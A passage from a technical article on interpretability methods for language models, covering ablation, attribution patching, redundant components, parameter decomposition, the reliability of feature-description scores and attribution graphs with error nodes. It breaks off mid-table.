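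On the task with Mary and John, most of the measured damage was excess. For the median attention head or MLP layer, this optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Inflated scores are acceptable in a screen if they rank components correctly, but zero ablation also gave the worst ranking. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of a more careful ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

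Other evidence is mixed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive, because more components had to stay in the network to keep it performing well. But when *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components behind particular predictions, the three usual replacements gave results within seven percentage points of each other. That experiment counted how often the prediction broke, which is a much coarser measure than the size of the damage.

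Optimal ablation needs a separate optimisation for every component, which makes it hard to use when screening a million features. But zero is a more reasonable replacement value for an autoencoder feature than for an attention head, because most features are already zero on most tokens.

### Estimating every effect from one pass

Even the simplest ablation requires running the network again for every component. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, which says how fast the measure changes when each component's activity changes slightly. The backward pass that researchers use in training gives the gradient for every component at once. If an ablation would change component $i$'s activity by $\delta_i$, then

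$$\underbrace{L(a_i+\delta_i)-L(a_i)}_{\text{true effect}}\ \approx\ \underbrace{\delta_i\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}}_{\text{estimate}}$$

The estimate assumes that the network's output changes linearly around its current state. This works for small changes, but removing a component is often a large change, so the estimate can be inaccurate.

Attention is a common source of error in gradient estimates. Suppose a head chooses between two earlier tokens, and the first token's attention score is 10 higher than the second's. The head then puts 99.995% of its weight on the first token, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is only 0.000045. If an intervention lowers the first token's score by 20, the gradient predicts that its weight will fall by 0.0009, but it actually falls by 0.9999. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100, so a component responsible for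 the whole choice would look irrelevant. *AtP* (2024) found many such misses among the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. Its correction calculates the change in attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between components and found a weak fit ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice the true effects.

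The errors may be fairly easy to correct. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from the curve's second-order term, which one extra calculation can supply. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four of GPT-2's components accounted for 80% of the error, so measuring those four exactly would remove most of it. Running exact ablations only on the components with the highest estimated effects catches overestimates but misses components whose effects the gradient wrongly puts near zero, so it would be sensible to test some components with low estimates too.

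### Activity, readable information and connections

Components that respond more specifically do not appear to be more important in Munigety's comparison of ten name features. The "Sid" feature was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when it was the wrong one, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. The "Jane" feature had a ratio of only 19, but removing it caused a drop of 1.16 logits. Across the ten features, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of removal was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that more specific features matter less.

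Information can also be present in a network without the network using it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, while the model was instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

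Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The shared features were likely to have a larger effect, since the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The small effect of the probe-only features on the answer is more informative, given that removing them shifted the probe's reading by 24%.

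Counting a component's connections doesn't work well either. A component may feed a thousand others whose responses cancel out, while another may feed a single neuron that settles the answer. (Influence in an attribution graph, a map of how components affect each other on one prompt, gives each connection a weight, but it is still a different quantity from the effect of removal.)

### Necessary and sufficient components

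A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if removing everything else leaves the behaviour intact. A set can easily be one without the other.

The components in *Through the Looking Glass* were necessary, because replacing them quickly broke the prediction. With only those components kept, the prediction survived in 33% of cases when the others were set to zero and in 3% when the others were resampled. Setting the others to zero also removes components that support other answers, which can give the right answer a higher score than in the intact model. A good result on a keep-only test may therefore come partly from removing those competing components.

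In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for small sufficient sets of connections in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each connection by the size of the vector it carried, kept the highest scorers and checked the output. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability. Some of the other 99% supply the rest of the probability, and others might have produced the same token if the researchers had kept them instead, so a connection left out of the set is not necessarily idle.

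### Two components that do the same job

Removing one component at a time is most misleading when components are redundant. For example, suppose two hypothetical components, A and B, each write 1 when a text contains an open bracket. A later neuron adds their outputs, capping the sum at 1. The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.9 if the neuron is at 1 and 0.1 if it is at 0. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

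| Removed | A + B | Neuron | Probability of the bracket | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.197 |

A screen would give both components an importance of exactly zero, although the model can't close brackets without them. The gradient doesn't show their importance either, because the neuron is on the flat part of its curve, where a small change to A or B has no effect.

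Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads copy the right name to the output in the task with Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the right name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. These backups do little while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component if researchers look only at its activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone.

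Their solution is to measure every other head twice, with the main heads in place and with them gone, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u(S)=\text{effect of removing }u\text{ once }S\text{ is gone}\;-\;\text{effect of removing }u\text{ alone}$$

If $S$ contained only A, component B's effect would grow from 0 to 2.197. In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best gradient method that uses only the intact network.

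But the researcher has to know what to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. They could choose the right three heads because earlier work had already mapped this behaviour. In a screen without that earlier work, A and B would both score zero, and the researcher would have no reason to start with either.

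### A component that matters on one input in ten thousand

Averaging can also hide components that are rarely important but matter a lot when they are. Suppose a component matters for one next-token prediction in ten thousand, perhaps because it handles an unusual file format. Removing it raises the loss by 5 on those predictions, which is a very large increase, and changes nothing elsewhere. Its average importance is 5/10,000 = 0.0005, so it would rank below a component whose removal raises the loss on every prediction by a barely noticeable 0.001.

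The result also depends on which predictions happen to be sampled. A random sample of 2,000 predictions has an 82% chance of containing none that need the component, and the measured effect is then exactly zero. If the sample contains one, the average effect is 0.0025, five times too high. A sample needs about 30,000 predictions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Component | Result of a single-ablation screen on ordinary text | Result of a better-aimed test |
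|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.197 on bracket texts, with B already gone |
| B | 0 | 2.197 on bracket texts, with A already gone |
| The rare one | 0.0005 on average, and usually 0 in a small sample | 5 on the predictions that need it |

Feature 88,310, in the invented table near the start, had no explanation and an importance of 0.0%. It could be any of these three.

The rare case is easier to fix than the redundant one. A screen can record each component's largest effect along with its average. It can also test a feature only on text where the feature is active, which would raise the rare component's score to 5 if it is active only when needed. This second method doesn't help with a component that is always active but seldom makes a difference.

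### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) deal with parts of both problems in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides up the network's weights instead of its activity to find pieces that the network can do without in any combination.

A weight matrix $W$ turns one vector into another. VPD writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

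$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that reads a single direction, $v_c$, and writes a single direction, $u_c$. Given an input $x$, it contributes $u_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$, so it does nothing if $x$ is orthogonal to $v_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training pushes it to be small and unnecessary.

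At every token, a second network predicts a causal importance value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece. A value of 1 means that the output depends on the piece, and a value of 0 means that the network should manage with all, some or none of it. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each piece by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

If the importance value $g_c$ is 1, the piece stays at full strength whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c$ is 0, $r_c can set the piece's strength anywhere from zero to full. Training rewards low importance values but penalises any difference between the altered network's output and the original. Some of the $r_c$ are random, and the others are set by an adversary, an optimisation procedure that looks for the most damaging values.

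VPD requires the network to work when any combination of the unimportant pieces is removed, not only when all of them are. If it tested only the removal of all of them, a decomposition could pass with pieces that have nothing to do with how the network works. It could have one piece for each training text, designed to produce the right output on that text alone, plus one large piece to make the total match the original weights. Each text would then need only one piece. Testing other combinations rules this out, because the invented pieces interfere with each other when several are present, and the output goes wrong. It also means that VPD has to count two pieces that cancel each other out as important, since removing just one changes the output, even though removing both does not.

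If A and B from the bracket example were pieces of this kind, they couldn't both have an importance of 0, because the adversary would remove them together. But the network only needs one of them, and training favours low importance values, so VPD would probably mark one as important and the other as dispensable. It would then find the behaviour but miss that the second piece can also produce it. VPD handles the rare component better. If that component's importance is 1 on one token in ten thousand, its average is 0.0001, a hundred times the cut-off that Bushnaq and colleagues use to decide that a piece is in use.

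VPD split 24 weight matrices in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. Of these, 9,972 were in use, and an average token needed 205. In repeat runs with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features grew with the number available. A count of pieces in use therefore depends much less on the researcher's choices than a count of features does.

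Some pieces also span several of the units that people designed. One pair directs attention to the previous token across several attention heads, and the network needs both pieces on at least 96% of tokens. Screening heads one at a time would find only parts of this mechanism.

The decomposition is far from perfect. The original model's loss was 2.71. Removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces raised it to 2.84, a level the original had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the important pieces raised it to 2.94, equivalent to 12% of training. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the adversary searched for 20 steps and 40 when it searched for 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are vital.

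Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. Many unused pieces each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An adversary that removes only the negative noise can build up a large error without revealing anything about how the network works. In their evaluation, they therefore make the adversary use the same choices across a whole batch of texts. How much resistance is enough is still unknown.

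In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". When the researchers looked only for pieces that could produce "her" by themselves, they found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. Some of the six encode that a princess is female, and others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. But when the adversary could choose which of the other pieces to bring back, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her" only when no other active piece makes a different word more likely. A search that allowed for the adversary kept 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443.

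The researchers didn't try to explain all 150. In a similar search for the components that predict a closing angle bracket, they found one that was active over short stretches of text, apparently from some opening mark to some closing mark, but they couldn't work out which marks.

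## What makes a component unexplained

A component is unexplained if no available description of it passes a stated test. Whether this is true depends on who or what wrote the descriptions, on the test, and on the score that counts as a pass. If $E$ is the set of descriptions that people or programs have proposed for component $c$, $T(e,c)$ is the score of description $e$, and $\tau$ is the pass mark, then $c$ is unexplained when

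$$\max_{e\in E}\,T(e,c)<\tau$$

A component can therefore stop being unexplained without any change in the network. This happened to a feature of ESM-2, a language model for proteins in which each token is an amino acid. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activity and compared the features with labels in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. One feature was active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase (a type of enzyme) they tested, and never outside the region with that label. But the region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covered only 1.1% of it. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the feature's activity that falls inside the labelled region, with recall $R$, the share of the region that the feature covers:

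$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.011}{1+0.011}\approx 0.02$$

Simon and Zou's pass mark is 0.5, so the feature would count as unexplained. But they count a region as found if the feature is active anywhere in it, which raises the recall to 1 and also raises the F1 score.

Totals depend just as much on the test. Swiss-Prot labels covered less than 20% of the features in Simon and Zou's *InterPLM*. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, trained their own autoencoders on the same version of ESM-2 and reported that annotations covered 87% to 95% of features, depending on the layer. They used more kinds of annotation, including the local shape of the protein, but their test was also easier to pass. *InterPLM* required a close match, while they only required an annotation to predict the feature's activity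 better than chance, which they point out a weak prediction can do.

A describer that always gives an answer will give every component a description, so full coverage is not evidence that the descriptions are right. For example, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features of a larger protein model, and GPT-5 agents wrote a description for every one.

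### Four questions about one component

Even a correct description usually answers only one of these questions:

- What activates the component?
- What does it change downstream, in later layers or in the output?
- How does the network compute it?
- Why did training produce it?

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. This description makes clear what activates the feature, but not what the model does with the information or how earlier layers single out "state". The exception for "state" probably comes from training the autoencoder, because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature represents the word than when two do. It is still unclear why the language model itself would need a direction for "sta".

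The pronoun feature that EleutherAI reported, by contrast, has a clear effect on the output but no known pattern in its inputs. Paulo and colleagues call such components output features.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested descriptions by amplifying features. It found that standard descriptions, which are written from the text that activates a feature, failed to capture how the feature affects the output. Descriptions that used both inputs and outputs did best. Looking at outputs also helped the researchers find text that activates features previously thought to be dead. An entry that calls a component "unexplained" should therefore specify whether the unknown is what activates it or how it affects the output. Most published figures concern only what activates a component.

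### Why a description may be missing

A blank can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The describer failed | People can tell which new passages activate the component, or a revised description passes on fresh text |
| The component mixes several things | Its passages fall into groups, and each group has a good description that doesn't fit the others |
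| The decomposition produced an artefact | The pattern changes when someone retrains the autoencoder, or a neighbouring feature covers arbitrary exceptions |
| The concept is missing from the catalogue | A description from outside the catalogue passes |
| People have no concept for it | The activity is stable and has a consistent effect, and a program can predict it, but people can neither describe it nor recognise it |

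To tell a poor describer from a component with no clear pattern, researchers can test the component without a description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a judge sees five passages, four of which activate a feature, and picks the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 features of a small language model themselves and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. If a judge can reliably pick the right passage but no description passes, the describer is probably at fault.

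The intruder test is poor at detecting mixtures, though. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. Suppose the two are equally common. The four activating passages all share a topic one time in eight, and split two and two three times in eight. In both cases the intruder is the only passage without a partner, so a perfect judge finds it. The rest of the time, the split is three and one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the passage that is alone on its topic. Overall, the judge is right 75% of the time:

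$$\tfrac18+\tfrac38+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.75$$

This is better than the average in the real experiment, for a feature that has two unrelated meanings.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) can detect such mixtures because it scores each description in four ways. Clarity measures whether new text that a language model writes from the description activates the feature more than random text does. Responsiveness measures whether real passages that fit the description activate the feature more than real passages that don't. Purity is high if the feature's strongest activations occur only on passages that fit. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write more about the concept. For example, one feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because new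 sentences about belts didn't activate the feature, so the description needs rewriting. Another description captured its feature's main concept but was incomplete because the feature is polysemantic. Its purity was low because the feature was also strongly active on other things.

A feature can be an artefact even if its description passes every test. The descriptions of the "sta" and "state" features were accurate, and the expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only by reading them side by side. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real feature as an artefact. Many autoencoders have dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers suspected that these were a by-product of training. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions these features span from the network's activity and trained new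 autoencoders on the rest. This suppressed new dense features, which should have reappeared if the training procedure produced them regardless of the data.

A missing catalogue entry is the easiest cause to confirm. Simon and Zou found a group of similar features with no Swiss-Prot label and identified them as detectors of glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes that attach sugars. Biologists already knew about these enzymes. This cause matters mainly when researchers match components against a fixed list, because a language model can generate descriptions that aren't on any list.

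It is much harder to show that people have no concept for something. Setlur and colleagues come closest to a suitable method. They trained a program to predict each feature's activity from 44 measurements, mostly of the protein's local shape, and such a program can make predictions from a shape that nobody has named yet. Paulo and Belrose question whether a name is necessary. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which passages activate it. In their experiment, people mostly did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there was no sign that the language model recognised patterns that people couldn't, though a much stronger judge might.

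### How often is the feature at fault?

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to separate failures of the feature from failures of the describer. It shows an expert 20 passages that activate a feature, descriptions by three language models, and three scores for each description. The expert first looks for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, then decides whether each remaining feature has an adequate description. If it doesn't, the expert looks for what the descriptions missed, which could be a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a shared context, such as a topic. If the passages have nothing in common, the feature goes into a category called noisy activation.

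Three experts each spent about two hours on an autoencoder with 16,384 features. They gave a final category to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on each expert's judgments labelled the others.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Descriptions missed a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
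| Descriptions missed the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Concept split arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, about half of the features are well explained, and 84% to 89% of the failures are noisy features, so rewriting the describers' prompts would fix few of those failures.

However, the classifiers' labels are fairly unreliable. One of the researchers, helped by Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had judged. Measured against these labels, the experts' judgments had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The system deliberately showed experts ambiguous features, which are unusually difficult to label, so the classifiers probably did better on the other features. All three experts also found the same main cause, so it is plausible that most failures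 come from the features, but the exact share is very uncertain.

The "noisy" category can also include features that are not noise. For example, Zhang and Wang's two-topic feature and EleutherAI's pronoun feature could both look noisy to someone who reads 20 passages in a minute. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and output features may need categories of their own.

Scores alone were worse than the experts at finding noisy features. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed cut-offs on the scores, the system recognised only 10% of these features and labelled 58% of them well explained.

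### Why a score can't settle the matter

A feature can have a high simulation score even if it also responds to unrelated things. Puri and colleagues checked published feature descriptions for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and many had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were barely above average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity.

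The same feature can also get very different scores in different runs. van der Ben and colleagues scored features of two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the sample of activating passages, the text collection, the model that wrote the description, or the description's wording. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features}+\text{variance within a feature across runs}}$$

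A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means that differences between features' scores in one run don't predict the differences in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each table cell lists the smaller model's value first.

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
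| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Drawing different passages from the same collection changed how the features ranked. For three of the four scores, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would produce, or less. A list of features that score below a threshold on a single draw is probably just as unstable. Averages don't show this instability, as the smaller model's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections while individual features' scores rose and fell.

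Some of this variation may be real, since a feature for programming syntax should score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much less convincing. The study used one scoring model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact values may not carry over to other set-ups. Its advice to repeat the scoring on several draws and report how much the results agree still applies. Comparing the descriptions instead would not reveal the instability, because they stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

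Repeating the procedure doesn't correct a flaw that is present every time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this kind of flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. Passages that don't activate the feature have 3.6 marked tokens on average, and passages that do have 1.9. A rule that only counts marks was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the description. That rule needs to know how many marks the non-activating passages have, but a rule without that information still got 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

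A token's position in these passages also helps predict whether the feature is active on it. Neuronpedia cuts the passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the ninth token 91% of the time. Chen trained a 22.7-million-parameter model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using descriptions of the features. On features it hadn't seen in training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. An identical model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% as high. Always predicting the ninth token gave a correlation of 0.716, higher than either model.

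The 83% shows what a model can learn from the way the passages were cut, not how much of their score language models normally get without using the description. When Chen cut longer passages at random points, a commercial scoring model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions. Removing the clue from the number of marks changed the score of one original scoring model by only 0.001. A test planned in advance also didn't show that the position clue changes how features rank, although the test was probably too insensitive to rule this out.

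A score is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A pass mark of 0.7 means little on passages where always guessing the ninth token scores higher. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule that ignores the description, and the score with a shuffled description does not.

### Wrong labels that pass

A plausible but wrong label can do more harm than no label, because researchers have no reason to re-examine a component that seems to be explained. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied features that earlier researchers would have labelled as reasoning. The usual way to find such features is to compare step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and pick the features whose activity differs most. But step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore",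 so a feature that only detects "wait" would easily pass this comparison.

For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active, counting small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

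For 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro then proposed what each one detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activates the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that don't. None of the features passed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and many useful labels would probably fail such a hard search for exceptions. The result also doesn't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues say. But it is strong evidence against labelling a single feature "reasoning" just because the feature is more active on reasoning text.

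Ma and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical account of why autoencoders might produce such features. Suppose the network's activity on reasoning text is

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring word like "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread randomly over $n$ other directions. If all the directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the activity along each one by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Take $a=b=1$, $n=100$ and $\lambda=0.4$. The activity for "wait" falls from 1 to 0.8. The activity in each of the other directions is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of it disappears. The autoencoder keeps 64% of the squared activity for "wait" and only about 1% of the squared activity for the rest. Real autoencoders are more complicated, but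 this shows how one could preserve the word and lose the reasoning that comes with it.

### Is "unexplained" a fact about the investigators?

Several of these cases suggest that a component is "unexplained" only because investigators haven't found the explanation yet, not because of a property of the network. The recombinase feature was the same before and after Simon and Zou changed how they measured recall. Dense features looked like noise until Sun and Stolfo found that some track a token's position and others affect how certain the model's next-token prediction is.

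The best reply is that some components are harder to explain than others, and that this difficulty is a property of the component. If the same describer, with the same test and pass mark, repeatedly explains one feature and fails on another, the difference can't be due to the describer's limits, which are the same in both cases. Once the test and its texts are fixed, whether any description of at most 50 words would pass also doesn't depend on anyone's effort. Investigators can prove that such a description exists by finding one, but each failed search only makes its existence less likely.

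This reply works only if the failures are repeatable, and a single run can't establish that. If scores from one draw of passages have reliability $\rho$, the average over $k$ draws has reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For detection scores, van der Ben and colleagues found a $\rho$ of 0.178 in the smaller model and 0.071 in the larger one. Reaching a reliability of 0.75, the usual standard for "good", would require averaging 14 draws in the smaller model and 40 in the larger. For simulation scores, $\rho$ was about zero, so there were no stable differences between features for averaging to reveal.

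Failure to explain a component after one run therefore mostly reflects the limits of the investigation. If the component remains unexplained across many draws, several describers and a test without descriptions, that becomes evidence about the component. For a feature, it still doesn't establish a fact about the network, because the feature's direction comes from the autoencoder. A different decomposition of the same activity might not produce that unexplained feature.

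## How much of a model is still unexplained

The residue of an analysis is everything it leaves unexplained in a model. This includes the reconstruction error as well as the unexplained components, so a list of unexplained features can't cover all of it.

### Activity that no feature captures

If an autoencoder's error comes from features it hasn't learned yet, training a larger autoencoder should reduce that error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tests how much of the error fits this explanation.

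Suppose the activity $x$ contains a property along a unit vector $v$, at right angles to everything else, and the autoencoder has no feature for it. The error then includes $(v\cdot x)\,v$, which is a linear function of $x$. Other errors are not linear. For example, if an autoencoder ignores a property when it is faint but reconstructs it perfectly when it is strong, the error grows with the property up to some cut-off and drops to zero beyond it.

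Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix $P$ that best predicts the error from the activity, and split the error accordingly:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\underbrace{Px}_{\text{linear error}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon(x)-Px}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The study used public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder, and shrank as autoencoders got wider. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at every width when the number of active features was held fixed. Larger and smaller autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

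This fits the idea that wider autoencoders pick up missing features but keep making some other kind of error. The evidence about what each part contains is weaker. A new autoencoder trained on each part of one error failed to reconstruct 54% of the variance of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part. Descriptions of the features from the linear part were about five percentage points more accurate than those from the nonlinear part. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, and the new autoencoder still failed to reconstruct more than half of the variance of the supposedly learnable part.

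The network's predictions depend on both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues replaced a layer's activity with the reconstruction plus one of the two parts, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps doing slightly better. Later layers may use information in the nonlinear error, or leaving it out may put the activity in a state that those layers never normally receive, a problem that also makes ablations hard to interpret.

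The paper also recounts a dispute over how damaging these errors are. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that they raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Other researchers later found that the gap disappeared when they made the random changes along the difference between two real activity vectors. So the errors are probably not unusually harmful, but they do lie in directions the network is sensitive to.

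*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model predict about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a computation from the prompt to the answer requires features at many layers, so the errors from the autoencoders accumulate.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

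In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a replacement model in which learned features from a cross-layer transcoder take the place of every MLP layer. Each feature takes its input from the running vector at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% with 10 million features on an 18-layer model, and 21.7% with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model.

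The replacement for the 18-layer model had an error of just 11.5%, but it agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about half the time. Errors compound because each layer works with input that earlier errors have distorted. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on it, record what the features miss at every layer and token, and add these errors to the replacement model. They also fix the attention weights and the factors that rescale the running vector at their values from this run. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier in the network.

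An attribution graph maps these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. An edge's weight is the activation of its source feature multiplied by the strength of the connection. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the replacement model doesn't explain how the errors arise, so a computation can't be traced back past them.

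Error nodes almost completely stopped the investigation of one prompt. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find what had activated the refusal features. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen also report that error nodes often block the circuits they want to trace. Their report is part of a replication by researchers from five organisations, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce.

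### Two scores for the same graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from error nodes. They first make every edge weight positive and scale the weights so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. The matrix $A$ holds the results, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. $A$ gives the influence of nodes on their direct neighbours, $A^2$ gives influence over two steps, and so on. Total influence is the sum over paths of every length:

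$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Take an invented graph with one token T, two features F1 and F2, two error nodes E1 and E2, and an output O.

| Receiving node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| F1 | 100% from T |
| F2 | 60% from F1, 40% from E1 |
| O | 80% from F2, 20% from E2 |

To find a node's influence on the output, multiply the shares along the path between them. (With several paths, add the results.) These numbers are the output's row of $B$:

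| Node | Calculation | Influence on O |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
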